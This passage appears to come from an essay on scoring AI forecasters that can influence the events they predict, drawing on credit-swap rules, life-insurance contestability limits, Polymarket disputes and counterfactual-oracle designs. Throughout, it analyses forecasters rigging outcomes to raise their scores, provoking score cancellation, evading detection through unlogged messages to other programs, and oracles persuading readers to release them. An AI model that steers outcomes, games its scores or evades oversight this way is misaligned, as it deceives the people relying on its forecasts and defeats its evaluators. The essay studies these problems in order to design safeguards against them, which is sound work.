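A committee can also disagree about documents that everyone can read. Jones Day's *Important Guidance On Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) describes a split over Ardagh, a packaging company whose creditors had agreed to a restructuring that was not yet complete. An outside panel decided on 15 December 2025 that a restructuring event had occurred by 7 October. More than $3.5 billion of swaps depended on the decision. The dispute did not involve the deterioration requirement, and it was the first that the committee had referred to a panel in almost a decade. Still, swap traders can wait through ten weeks of legal argument over one event,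 but that would be impractical for an evaluator with thousands of forecasts to score.

### The event with and without the forecaster

ISDA's committee asks why a company missed a payment, but a judge of forecasts would need to know how far the forecaster changed the event's probability. The judge would have to compare the probability given everything the forecaster did with the probability if it had published nothing and done nothing. In the concert example, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6 when the forecaster publishes a forecast of 1.

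A judge cannot learn either number from the concert. Suppose it sells out, and that the forecast never puts anyone off buying a ticket. Of every 100 such concerts, 60 would sell out anyway and the forecast adds another 20, so it causes one sell-out in four. Even a judge who knew both probabilities exactly would conclude, for each sell-out, that the forecast probably did not cause it. A judge who cancelled scores only when the forecaster had probably caused the event would therefore cancel none, even though the forecaster had steered every time.

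The same is true of a forecaster that buys all the remaining seats. It makes a sell-out certain, but 60 of its 100 sell-outs would have happened without it. The judge should therefore ask whether the forecaster raised the event's probability and by how much, instead of the ordinary question about a single loss, which is whether it would have happened anyway. This is an inference from the concert example, and ISDA's guidance does not use probabilities.

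Logs of a forecaster's purchases, messages and trades help most in detecting influence through actions other than the forecast itself. If 150 seats were left and the forecaster bought all 150, a judge needs little statistical analysis to see its influence. The logs have to cover everything the forecaster could use, including other programs that might act for it. They are less useful for detecting influence through the forecast, because a record of how many fans opened the forecast page does not show how many bought a ticket because of the forecast.

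A control group can measure that effect. The evaluator publishes the forecasts for a randomly chosen half of a large set of similar concerts, hides the rest, and compares the two sell-out rates. By the usual formula for two proportions, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, distinguishing a sell-out rate of 0.8 from 0.6 takes about 80 concerts in each group. If readers react weakly and a forecast of 1 raises the probability only to 0.62, it takes about 9,300. The result is an average, so it does not identify which concerts sold out because of the forecasts. To measure influence through other actions, the evaluator would have to withhold the tools instead of the forecast.

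The third source of evidence is a comparison forecast from someone who has the same information but no tools or audience. If the comparison forecast is 0.6 and the original is 1, the original forecaster may be steering the outcome, or it may have heard that a fan club is about to reserve the last block of seats. One such gap justifies checking the logs, but little more. The evidence of steering is stronger if the original forecaster repeatedly does better than the comparison only when people can read its forecasts, because superior knowledge would not explain this pattern well.

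Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, formalize the judge's question. They call an event riggable if an agent can change its probability by acting differently, and unriggable otherwise. Their policy counterfactual replaces a riggable event with an unriggable one, namely whether the original event would have happened if the agent had always followed some default policy.

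In their example, also set at a concert, a robot at the door gives wristbands to people it thinks are over 18, and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Humans check only one person in a hundred. If the robot maximises its total reward, it gives everyone a wristband. This earns it 0.99 per person on average, against about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to those who look old enough. The designers can remove this incentive by rewarding drinks according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot always checked identity cards, because handing out extra wristbands does not change that.

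By analogy, an evaluator could score the forecast on whether the concert would have sold out if the forecaster had published nothing and bought nothing. Steering the outcome would then not raise the forecaster's score. But nobody can check what ticket sales would have been, as they could check a customer's age. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent and the designers share an accurate model of the world. A judge with such a model of ticket sales would already know the 0.6, and Chan's audit ran into the same difficulty.

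### What a cancelled score should pay

When a manufactured default fails ISDA's test, the seller owes nothing. An insurer that cancels a policy may return the premium. A forecaster has paid no premium, so the evaluator has to choose a number to replace the cancelled score. The calculations that follow are inferences from the Brier score and the concert example, not published results.

If a cancelled score is replaced with zero, the forecaster gets the best possible Brier score. An honest forecaster that expects to score −0.24 on the concert question could therefore raise its expected score by 0.24 by getting caught influencing the outcome. It might buy one ticket in its own name and leave the receipt where the evaluator will find it. Leaving the question out of the forecaster's average creates a weaker incentive to get caught. A forecaster that averages −0.15 on its other questions can expect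 a better average if a question on which it expects −0.24 is left out.

A fixed negative score for cancellation works better for some questions than others. A score of −0.24 makes cancellation neutral for the concert. The same score makes cancellation slightly attractive for a fair coin, where an honest forecaster expects −0.25, but a heavy loss for an event with a probability of 0.95, where an honest forecaster expects about −0.05.

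It might seem fairer to pay each forecaster what its own forecast implies it should expect. That is −f(1 − f), or −0.24 for a forecast of 0.6. Suppose, though, that the forecaster believes the probability is 0.6, cannot influence the event, and faces a 10% chance of cancellation whatever it does. Its expected score is

0.9 × [−(f − 0.6)² − 0.24] − 0.1 × f(1 − f)

The slope of this expression is 0.98 − 1.6f, which is zero at f = 0.6125. The forecaster does best by exaggerating a little, because a bolder forecast earns more if the evaluator cancels.

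The expression equals the expected score under Chan's formula with α equal to 0.1, because one time in ten the evaluator scores the forecast as though the forecast probability were the true one. The best forecast is therefore 1 when the cancellation rate is above about 44%, as it was when α was above that value. An evaluator who adopted this payment to deal with steering would give forecasters an incentive to misreport even on events that nobody can steer.

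The score for a cancelled question therefore must not depend on the forecaster's own report. The evaluator can instead use a third party's forecast, r, and set the score to −r(1 − r). The original forecaster cannot change that score, so honest reporting still maximizes its expected score as long as it cannot affect the chance of cancellation. The third party must not see the original forecast, because it might copy it, and the two must have no way to cooperate. A confident third party can still give the forecaster a reason to provoke cancellation. If the third party forecasts 0.9, the score for a cancelled question is −0.09, and a forecaster that believes 0.6 would raise its expected score by 0.15 by provoking cancellation.

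Giving the original forecaster the score that the third party actually received is worse. If the original forecaster buys the seats, the concert sells out and a third party that forecast 0.6 scores −0.16. The original forecaster would then receive −0.16 as its punishment for rigging the result, which is better than the −0.24 it would have received on average for an honest forecast.

This can be repaired by measuring everything against the third party. The evaluator subtracts the third party's score from the forecaster's on every question, and a cancelled question pays zero. An honest forecaster with belief q then expects

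(r − q)²

on each question it cannot influence, which is never less than zero. By its own lights it has nothing to gain from cancellation, however easy or hard the question. It can still gain from steering, if nobody notices. With a third party at 0.6, a forecaster that says 0.99 and buys the seats gets about 0.16 if it escapes detection and zero if it does not, while an honest forecast of 0.6 gets zero.

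### Making the forecaster indifferent

Two more of Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods bear on the payment. They call the first effective disbelief. Suppose that an agent receives a constant reward c whenever some event Z happens, and that it cannot change the probability of Z. Its expected reward is

P(Z) × c + (1 − P(Z)) × (expected reward if Z does not happen)

The agent's choices affect only the last factor, so it behaves exactly as if it believed that Z could never happen. If Z is the cancellation of a score, the forecaster makes the same forecast it would make if scores were never cancelled, whatever the size of c.

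The theorem requires Z to be unriggable, and a penalty for steering cannot meet that condition. Cancelling scores regardless of what forecasters do leaves honest forecasters undisturbed, but it does not discourage steering. If cancellation depends on steering, the forecaster has some control over Z, and the size of c then matters a great deal.

Their second method, the corrective reward, is an amount added to an agent's reward when its designers switch it from one reward function to another. It equals what the agent could have expected under the old function minus what it expects under the new one, so the agent has no reason to hurry or resist the switch. For a cancelled forecast, the corrective reward is the score that the forecaster would have expected without the cancellation.

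The time at which the evaluator calculates the expected score matters as much as the formula. A forecaster that has said 0.99 and already bought the remaining seats expects a score of almost zero, which is close to the best possible. If the evaluator compensates it based on that expectation, the forecaster keeps everything it gained by steering the outcome. The evaluator would have to calculate the expected score as of the moment before the forecaster acted, which again requires the probability without the forecaster's influence.

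Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that an agent would expect to lose nothing by deleting its own corrective reward, so it has no reason to preserve the mechanism. They suggest a slight change to the formula to make it more stable. Indifference alone is less than an evaluator needs here. It removes the agent's reason to seek or avoid a cancellation, but the agent can still gain by steering outcomes undetected.

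### When only one outcome can be cancelled

Quinn Emanuel object that ISDA's amendment does nothing about manufactured non-defaults, in which the sellers of swaps keep a failing company alive. Sellers of swaps on the retailer RadioShack agreed to a rescue package that kept it going past 20 December 2014, when the contracts expired, so they paid nothing. A seller of swaps on the newspaper publisher McClatchy tried to arrange a refinancing that would have moved the debt to a subsidiary, leaving the swaps to cover a parent company with no debt to default on. Such cases are hard to police because the committee starts work when somebody reports a default, and these cases have no default to report.

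A judge of forecasts would be tempted in the same direction, since a suddenly full hall attracts more suspicion than a half-empty one. The effect on honest forecasts follows from the idea of a bet that is called off if some condition fails, which was used by Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who defined probability in terms of betting in the 1930s. *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* (2019) describes how such a bet works. The bettor pays a price, receives the prize or nothing if the condition holds, and gets the price back if it doesn't. The fair price for a prize of 1 is the probability of winning given that the condition holds. *Compound conditionals as random quantities and Boolean algebras* (2022) explains that one ignores the cases in which the bet is off when checking whether a set of such prices is consistent.

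*Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) applies the same principle to scores. If a forecast is scored with a proper scoring rule only when some condition holds, the best forecast is the event's probability given that condition.

Now suppose an evaluator cancels the scores for half of the sell-outs and none of the failures, and gives a fixed score for each cancellation instead. Of 100 concerts with a true probability of 0.6, 60 sell out and 40 do not. The evaluator cancels the scores for 30 sell-outs, leaving 30 sell-outs and 40 failures to score. The best forecast is therefore 30/70, or about 0.43. Excluding the fixed scores, it averages −0.171 per concert over all 100 concerts, against −0.192 for a forecast of 0.6. Readers would see a forecast below one half for a concert that the forecaster expects to sell out, even though the forecaster did not influence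 any outcome.

In general, if the evaluator cancels a share a of sell-outs and a share b of failures, the best forecast's odds are the true odds multiplied by (1 − a)/(1 − b). If the shares are equal, the best forecast is still 0.6. An evaluator who knew the shares could undo the distortion by dividing the forecast's odds by the same factor. For example, a forecast of 0.43 means odds of 3 to 4, and dividing by a factor of 1/2 gives 6 to 4, or 0.6. But this works only if the forecaster expected the same shares that the evaluator uses in the correction.

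It is simpler to decide which concerts to investigate before anyone knows the results. Even then, the share of scores cancelled may differ between full and empty halls, because some kinds of steering leave more evidence than others. For example, a forecaster that fills a hall by buying seats leaves receipts, while one that empties it by spreading a rumour about the band may leave nothing the evaluator can find.

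ISDA's amendment goes further than cancelling the bet, because it treats a manufactured default as no default and the buyer does not get its payments back. An evaluator who copied this would record a rigged sell-out as not sold out. The best honest forecast would drop to 0.30, since only 30 of the 100 concerts would count as sold out. Worse, a forecaster could state 0.01, buy the remaining seats as openly as possible, and score −0.0001 once the evaluator reversed the result.

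### How much detection it takes to deter steering

An evaluator who has chosen a payment also needs to know how often it must detect steering to make honesty more profitable than steering. Let d be the probability of detecting a forecaster that steers, and let a now be the false-alarm rate, the probability of accusing one that does not. The conditions below are again original inferences for the concert, and they assume that false alarms are equally common for both outcomes.

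First, let a cancelled score be worth −0.24, which an honest forecaster expects anyway. False alarms then cost it nothing. A forecaster that publishes 1 expects −0.20 if it escapes detection, a gain of 0.04, so overall it expects

−0.20(1 − d) − 0.24d = −0.20 − 0.04d

This is better than −0.24 for any detection rate d below 1, and equal to it at d = 1. The same holds for buying the seats, where the expected score is about −0.24d. Cancellation removes the gain in the cases the evaluator catches, but it never leaves the forecaster worse off than if it had not tried.

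The evaluator can instead impose a score of −1, the worst possible Brier score. A forecaster that publishes 1 now expects −0.20 − 0.80d, and an honest one expects −0.24 − 0.76a. Steering is the worse choice when

d > 0.05 + 0.95a

For a forecaster that buys the seats, with the cost of the seats left out, the condition is d > 0.24 + 0.76a. The minimum detection rates are:

| False-alarm rate | To deter publishing 1 | To deter buying the seats |
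|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 24% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 31.6% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 46.8% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 62% |

A larger penalty lowers these rates. At −10, the condition for publishing 1 is approximately d > 0.004 + 0.996a. But no matter how large the penalty is, the evaluator must accuse steering forecasters more often than honest ones, so accusing forecasters at random does not deter steering.

This scheme also penalises honest forecasters through false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, each expects to lose 0.076 per question, almost twice what it could have gained by publishing 1. At the same false-alarm rate, if 5 forecasts in 100 involve steering and the evaluator detects 60% of them, it penalises 3 of those and 9 or 10 honest forecasts. These rates satisfy both conditions in the table, so the scheme deters steering even though about three quarters of its penalties fall on honest forecasts.

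If a system is still in training, wrongly penalising it also changes how it forecasts. Bold forecasts that come true look like successful steering, so an evaluator may be quicker to suspect them. If it is, training will discourage bold forecasts even when the forecaster simply knew more. And if the evaluator reliably detects influence that leaves receipts but misses messages to other programs, training will favour influencing outcomes through those messages.

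Small exaggerations are the hardest to deter. A forecast of 0.7 for the concert gains only 0.01, and with a false-alarm rate of 10% the evaluator needs to detect it only 11.2% of the time, slightly more often than it accuses honest forecasters. Even that may not be achievable. This forecast raises the true probability from 0.6 to 0.65, and a control-group test would need nearly 1,500 concerts in each group to find the difference, compared with about 80 for a forecast of 1. As the exaggeration shrinks, the reward falls in proportion, while the number of concerts needed to detect the exaggeration rises roughly with the inverse square of its size.

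## Time limits for challenging a score

Finding out whether a forecaster steered an event can take months, because a control-group test may need hundreds of concerts. An evaluator therefore has to decide how long a score can be challenged. Life insurers have worked under similar limits for more than a century.

### The two-year limit in life insurance

Life insurance applicants answer questions about their health and may have to take a medical examination. The insurer uses this information to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. If it later discovers a false answer, it may seek rescission, which voids the policy from the start.

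In the United States, an insurer can normally contest a life insurance policy over misrepresentations in the application only during the contestability period, usually the policy's first two years. During that period, it can check the application against medical records and other evidence. The MoneyGeek consumer guide *What Is the Life Insurance Contestability Period?* explains that the insurer must prove a material misrepresentation, meaning one that mattered to its decision to insure. Minor mistakes do not automatically void the policy.

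After two years the policy becomes incontestable, and the insurer must pay even if the applicant lied. The Supreme Court of California enforced this deadline despite fraud in *Amex Life Assurance Co. v. Superior Court* (1997). A man who knew he was HIV positive denied it on his application and sent someone else to the medical examination. The stand-in showed no identification and was four inches taller and 30 pounds heavier than the applicant had claimed to be. Amex issued the policy and collected premiums until the man died, 25 months later. It compared the records and had an expert examine the signatures only after his death. The court agreed that the fraud would clearly have justified rescinding the policy in the first two years, but held that Amex was too late.

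The two-year period runs only while the insured person is alive. If the insured dies after 18 months, the beneficiaries cannot make the policy incontestable by waiting six more months to claim.

Insurers introduced these clauses because the public did not trust them to pay benefits many years later. Most states then made the clauses compulsory. Without them, insurers tended to collect premiums for years and look for a misstatement only when somebody claimed. By then the insured, who was the beneficiaries' best witness, was usually dead. A deadline makes the insurer investigate while the evidence is fresh. A federal judge conceded in 1932 that a deadline also helps some dishonest people, but thought the security it gave the honest majority justified this.

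Some corrections are still possible after the deadline. According to a life-insurance textbook on the IMMS website, an insurer can rescind a policy over a misstated age only during the contestable period, but it can still adjust the benefit later to match the true age.

### The suicide exclusion

Life policies also commonly exclude suicide for a limited time. This limit depends on when the death occurs, whereas the contestability period depends on when the insurer objects. Missouri allows the exclusion for one year after the policy starts and, for any increase in benefits, one year after the increase. The insurer must refund all premiums paid for the excluded cover. *HB 2719*, a bill introduced in the Missouri House of Representatives in 2026, proposed extending both periods to two years.

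In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Northwestern Mutual Life Insurance Company v. Johnson* (1920), Justice Holmes held that an insurer cannot refuse to pay because of suicide once the period stated in the policy has ended, unless state law provides otherwise. Some legislatures had required insurers to pay unless the buyer already intended suicide when taking out the policy. With a fixed period, courts don't have to determine what the buyer intended.

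In Australian life-insurance data, suicides were significantly less frequent during the exclusion period, commonly 13 months, and more frequent in the two years after it. *A study on the effect of exclusion period on the suicidal risk* (Yip and Chen) reports that the risk in Hong Kong was also higher than usual after the customary 12-month period. These population figures do not show that the limit itself changed behaviour, because people already at higher risk may be more likely to buy insurance.

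### How Polymarket settles disputed outcomes

Polymarket already sets a time limit for challenging the result of a forecast. Once an event's outcome is known, someone proposes a result and puts up a bond, typically $750, which they lose if the proposal is wrong or too early. Under the current rules, anyone then has two hours to dispute it by putting up an equal bond. If nobody does, the market pays out.

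A first dispute leads to a new proposal, and a second sends the question to a vote by holders of UMA's digital token. UMA is the system Polymarket uses to settle most of its markets. Token holders debate the evidence online for 24 to 48 hours, and voting then takes about another 48 hours. Polymarket expects a disputed market to take four to six days in all.

Some Polymarket markets now restrict who can propose a result, although Polymarket still describes proposing as open to anyone. Anyone can still dispute a result. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) explains that since September 2025 Polymarket has been able to limit proposals to people with a good record, currently at least five proposals in six months and about 95% accuracy. In the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%.

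The four to six days are an estimate, not a deadline. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of software that links UMA to Polymarket's newer contracts, found no automatic limit on how long a market can stay unresolved.

In March 2025, a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States raised doubts about the voters. *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, published by Web3 Is Going Just Great, reports that traders had put $7 million into the market. It settled as "yes" after one large holder of the UMA token cast a substantial number of the votes, even though the two countries had reached no agreement and Polymarket had clarified that it was too early to settle. Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted its clarification but refused to give refunds. Under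 its current rules, voters should consider clarifications, but they still decide the outcome.

The Defiant (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, reports that a Wall Street Journal investigation found that the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets, and that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer. The system still does not stop people from judging their own bets, though these figures do not show that self-interested votes changed the results. A near-unanimous vote is weak reassurance when so few accounts hold so much of the voting power. In June 2026, 98.6% of the voting power backed "no" on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by the end of May, but The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) describes a backlash from traders.

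UMA's voters decide what happened, regardless of who caused it. When Coinbase's chief executive read out the words that traders had bet on, voters in a dispute could have considered only whether he had said them. A two-hour limit may be enough for checking a public statement, but judging whether a forecaster influenced the outcome depends on private logs and on estimates of what would have happened otherwise.

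### Provisional and final scores

A similar procedure could be used for an AI forecaster's scores, though this design is an inference from insurance and market practice. After the event, the evaluator calculates a provisional score and saves the forecaster's logs. During a fixed review period, anyone with evidence that the forecaster changed the event's probability can challenge the score. If no challenge succeeds, the score becomes final. If one does, the evaluator replaces the score with whatever payment it announced in advance.

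The review period has to start when the outcome is settled, because the forecaster can influence the outcome until then. If the period started with the forecast, it could end while the forecaster was still influencing the outcome. A life insurer can start its review period when it issues the policy, because the applicant's statements it wants to check already exist.

An insurer also has a strong reason to investigate, because it pays the claim if it misses a fraud. A developer that scores its own model may have no such reason and could let the deadline pass. Outsiders therefore need the right to challenge, as they have on Polymarket, and enough access to the logs to exercise that right.

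Bonds could discourage careless accusations. If challengers lose b when they are wrong and gain r when they are right, a challenge is worthwhile only if they think the probability of success is above

b / (b + r)

A challenger who loses a bond if the challenge fails and earns a reward if it succeeds can expect to profit only if the chance of success is above one half when the bond and reward are equal, or above three quarters when the bond is three times the reward. A large bond protects honest forecasters from false alarms, but it also deters challenges based on statistical evidence, which rarely gives that much confidence about a single event.

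A developer could publish provisional scores but should not train on them or use them to choose between checkpoints. Otherwise the forecaster would benefit from a score before anyone had a chance to challenge it.

### A training update cannot be refunded

A developer that has trained a model on a score cannot undo the score's effect as easily as an insurer can return premiums after refusing to pay under a suicide exclusion. This is because every later update starts from the model that the earlier one produced.

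Suppose a trainer moves the concert forecast a tenth of the way towards each outcome, counting a sell-out as 1 and a failure as 0. The forecast starts at the honest 0.6, and a rigged sell-out raises it to 0.64. Fans react to each published forecast as in Chan's formula with α = 0.5. When the evaluator cancels the rigged score ten concerts later, the forecast is still 0.024 too high on average.

Subtracting the original 0.04 would make it 0.016 too low, because the later training had already removed part of the error. The developer has three better choices:

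| Choice | Effect on the concert forecast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay every update until the score is final | The rigged score never enters training | The model learns later |
| Restore the checkpoint from before the rigged concert | Returns to 0.6 | The model loses what it learned from the ten other concerts |
| Retrain from that checkpoint without the rigged concert | About 0.010 too high on average | More computing, and some error remains |

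Removing the rigged score from the records and retraining still leaves an error, because the inflated forecasts helped to sell out some of the ten later concerts.

Restoring and retraining also become impractical when cancellations are frequent. If a developer updates a model every day on 1,000 scores, and the evaluator later cancels one score in 1,000 at random, about 63% of the daily updates will contain at least one cancelled score. The developer would constantly have to return to old checkpoints. It is better to routinely delay training until scores are final, and to restore and retrain only when serious steering is discovered afterward.

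### Short and long review periods

A short review period favours steering that takes a long time to discover. In the earlier example with a penalty score of −1 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, buying the remaining seats was unprofitable only if the evaluator caught at least 31.6% of the forecasters that did so. Suppose the evaluator would eventually catch 60%, half of them in the first 30 days and half of the rest in the next 30. It would catch 30% with a 30-day limit, so steering would still be slightly profitable, and 45% with a 60-day limit, which is enough to deter steering.

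The average also hides differences in how quickly evidence appears. If receipts for tickets come to light within 20 days but messages to another program only after 200, a 90-day limit rules out any challenge based on the messages. Training can then favour sending messages, even if the forecaster does not know that a deadline exists.

In *United Fidelity Life Insurance v. Emert*, a 1996 California case, the insurer argued that a policyholder had concealed his illness and his specialist's name, then intentionally waited to claim for disability until the period for contesting the policy had ended. The court refused to make an exception to the incontestability clause for such conduct, because the clause places the burden of discovering fraud on the insurer.

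A strict time limit is harder to justify for forecasting scores than for life insurance. A forecaster's logs can be kept indefinitely, whereas a dead policyholder cannot testify, and a model does not need the peace of mind that a family gets from an incontestable policy. But human forecasters have an interest in keeping their pay, and developers need a point at which they can begin training. One compromise is to make scores final for ordinary purposes but allow a late challenge if someone hid the evidence. The evaluator could then correct the public record and keep the score out of future training runs, much as a life insurer can still adjust a benefit for a misstated age.

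A long review period catches more steering but slows learning. If a model forecasts concerts a week ahead and learns from each result immediately, it can go through 52 rounds of forecast, score and update in a year. With a 90-day review, each round takes 97 days, so the model can complete only three a year. The developer can keep making forecasts during the review and can train the model on past events it could not have influenced, but the developer would still have to wait to learn whether the latest update worked.

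The delay is harder to work around for distant events. If an event is two years away, the forecaster has two years to influence the outcome, which gives the evaluator more to investigate. With a one-year review, the final score arrives three years after the forecast. The developer will probably have replaced the model by then, so the score can only help train a successor.

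## Counterfactual oracles: scoring only answers nobody has read

Exclusions, cancelled scores and review periods all require someone to judge how much a forecaster could influence, or did influence, an event. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a counterfactual oracle, which is scored only on answers that people never see. This design removes the need to judge influence through the forecast.

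### How the design works

An oracle that shuts down before anyone reads its answer, and never receives a reward, has no reason to manipulate its readers. It also has no reason to answer correctly. Armstrong and O'Rourke supply that reason by hiding a few answers at random and rewarding accuracy on those alone. One round, or episode, goes like this:

1. Someone asks about a measurable outcome, such as whether a concert will sell out.
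2. The oracle answers without any information about whether people will read the answer.
3. A random draw decides whether an erasure occurs. The probability is small, for example 1%.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the event, looks up the outcome in a source chosen in advance, and calculates the score.

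The shutdown in step 4 deals with Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst case, in which some answer would persuade readers to release the oracle. Once the oracle shuts down, the episode ends, so nothing readers do afterward can add to the oracle's reward.

Write F for the outcome, o for the answer and S for a proper scoring rule. Let I be 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if it does not. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

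and its expected value is

(probability of erasure) × (expected value of S(F, o), given erasure)

The oracle cannot affect the first factor, because the draw is random, and its answer cannot affect F in the second, because nobody reads it. McCarthy's assumption therefore holds in exactly the cases that are scored, and the proper scoring rule works as intended. For a yes-or-no event, the best answer is the probability that the event happens if nobody reads the answer.

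For the concert, that probability is 0.6. With a 1% erasure rate and the Brier score, an answer f has an expected reward of

0.01 × [−(f − 0.6)² − 0.24]

which is −0.0024 for an answer of 0.6 and −0.0040 for an answer of 1. Under ordinary scoring, 1 was the best forecast because it helped to fill the hall. Fans who read a forecast of 1 will still rush to buy tickets, but the oracle now receives zero on those occasions whatever they do.

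Armstrong and O'Rourke elsewhere call this method effective disbelief, applied here to the event that somebody reads the answer. As before, it works only if the oracle cannot influence the draw. An answer that somebody reads scores zero, the best possible Brier score, so an oracle that could influence the draw would do best by ensuring that people always read its answers.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with arrows for cause and effect. In an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward, so the oracle can raise its reward by changing the world. In the counterfactual version, a coin flip selects one of two modes. "Read mode" removes the arrows leading to the reward, and "reward mode" removes the arrow from the answer to the world, so neither mode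 has a complete path from the answer through the world to the reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If investors and customers saw them, each company earned 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the predicted one. A company that would normally earn 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network learned only from erasures, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published predictions. By the same formula, only a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true for that company.

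The scoring rule needs more care if the oracle also chooses what it is scored on. Suppose three bands have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of drawing the biggest crowd, and the oracle must name one band and give its probability. If the oracle honestly reports a probability p, its expected Brier score is −p(1 − p). That is −0.25 for the most likely band and −0.16 for the least likely, so the oracle does best by naming the least likely band. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead use rules that give a higher expected score for naming a likelier outcome. Under one such rule the expected score is p², which is 0.25 for the most likely band and 0.04 for the least likely.

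Their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of answers, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies on a stock exchange. The designers write the list so that nothing on it could persuade anyone to release the oracle. People read every answer, and the reward depends on what happens next. The restriction protects against escape but not against steering, since naming a stock can still make its price rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend the design for questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle replies. They also warn against splitting a long answer between several oracles. Two oracles limited to 5 bits each can jointly select one of 1,024 messages, and one of those might be dangerous even if no 5-bit message is.

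### A random draw instead of an exclusion

With a counterfactual oracle, a draw decides which answers count before anyone reads them or knows the outcome. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to prove that the oracle influenced the outcome, the way an insurer that suspects arson has to show who started the fire, and needs no test of intent or threshold of influence. The oracle can't get a good result counted or a bad one dropped. The draw also doesn't distort honest forecasts. As with a called-off bet, the best answer is the event's probability given that the score counts, and here the draw doesn't depend on how well tickets are selling.

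Scoring a random sample wouldn't help if people could still read the scored answers. Suppose an evaluator published every concert forecast and scored a random 1% of them. The expected score would be 0.01 × (−0.30 + 0.10f), and a forecast of 1 would still maximize it. The evaluator also has to hide the scored answers so that they can't affect the events they predict.

An AI system can be trained without scoring most of its answers. Insurers could not copy this method, because they cannot keep homeowners away from their houses and nobody would buy a policy that paid one claim in a hundred. This comparison is an inference, and Armstrong and O'Rourke do not discuss insurance.

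### When the unread answer is the useful one

Suppose a jam on the ring road is 80% likely if nobody hears a forecast, and 30% likely if drivers do, because many of them take another route. A counterfactual oracle answers 0.8. When a radio station broadcasts this forecast, a jam follows only 30% of the time. Across all the days it was broadcast, the forecast would average a Brier score of −0.46, compared with −0.21 for a forecast of 0.3.

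A road authority deciding whether to warn drivers needs the answer of 0.8. If it heard 0.3, it might decide no warning was needed and so cause the jam. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false once they act on them.

The unread answer is a forecast of what happens when nobody reads it, including whatever people would do anyway. If the police always direct traffic on busy mornings, the figure of 0.8 already includes the effect of their work.

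A driver who has just heard the broadcast needs the 0.3, and so does an ambulance service planning its routes. The oracle doesn't provide this number, but the evaluator can estimate it from the mornings when drivers heard the broadcast. The erased mornings serve as a control group for measuring the broadcast's effect, but they accumulate slowly, since a 1% erasure rate gives only about ten in 1,000 mornings.

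Heitzig (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*. People who ask a question expect to read the answer, so the assumption that nobody will read it is false. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer describes what would happen if nobody read it, rather than what will happen. This is a good objection on behalf of the driver, but it is weaker against the road authority, which can still decide whether drivers will hear anything.

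### The cost of hiding answers

With a 1% erasure rate, an oracle receives one score for every 100 questions. Estimating the concert's probability of 0.6 with a standard error of about 5 percentage points takes 100 scored concerts, or about 10,000 questions. At a 10% rate, it takes about 1,000 questions. People go without 100 answers in either case, so a higher rate mainly means that they miss those answers over a shorter period.

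Designers can speed up learning by asking many questions together and using one random draw to decide whether to hide or release all the answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest. They can also train a model on past events, then use erasures only to correct it.

Erasures are hardest to accept when the answer is important. A hospital, for example, would be reluctant to discard one in every 100 warnings about its patients. But if the designers exempt urgent questions from erasure, the oracle is never scored on them, so its reward gives it no incentive to answer them accurately. Reading a hidden answer after the draw is also harmful, because the answer can then influence the outcome used to score it.

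Some events are difficult to score automatically. A program can look up a share price, but it cannot tell whether a medical treatment works unless somebody gives the treatment to patients and records the results. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that somebody must do this even when the oracle's answer has been erased. If doctors would try a drug only on the oracle's recommendation, then after an erasure nobody tries the drug, and there is no result to score the answer against.

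Human judges can help with some of these questions. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that people can work out the correct answer themselves, as long as the oracle's answer stays hidden until they finish. A program can then compare the two answers. This would suit a question about how an expert would diagnose a patient, but it would be slow and expensive.

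### Several oracles

When an oracle's answer is erased before anyone reads it, the user may be tempted to ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this because people will probably read the second answer. The outcome used to score the first oracle would then depend on the second oracle's forecast, so the first oracle's best answer would no longer be the probability of the event without any forecast.

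This does not matter for the concert, because the only pair of answers that neither oracle can improve on by changing its own is 0.6 from both. It does matter for the bank from earlier, which has three self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose the probability of a run is 0.2 if depositors see no forecast, two oracles have separate 1% draws, and depositors read whichever answers are available (these figures are original calculations). If both oracles answer 0.88, an erasure usually hides only one answer. Depositors read the other and panic, so the probability of a run in each oracle's scored cases is also about 0.88. Both oracles are then accurate and neither has a reason to change its answer, even though the bank is likely to fail.

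Using a single draw for both oracles would solve this problem. Both answers would always be withheld together, and the best answer would again be 0.2. Keeping separate draws and scoring only when both answers are withheld would also work in theory, but that would happen only once in 10,000 occasions. To share a draw, competing companies would have to agree to withhold their answers at the same time, and a company that broke the agreement would be the only one with a forecast to sell that day.

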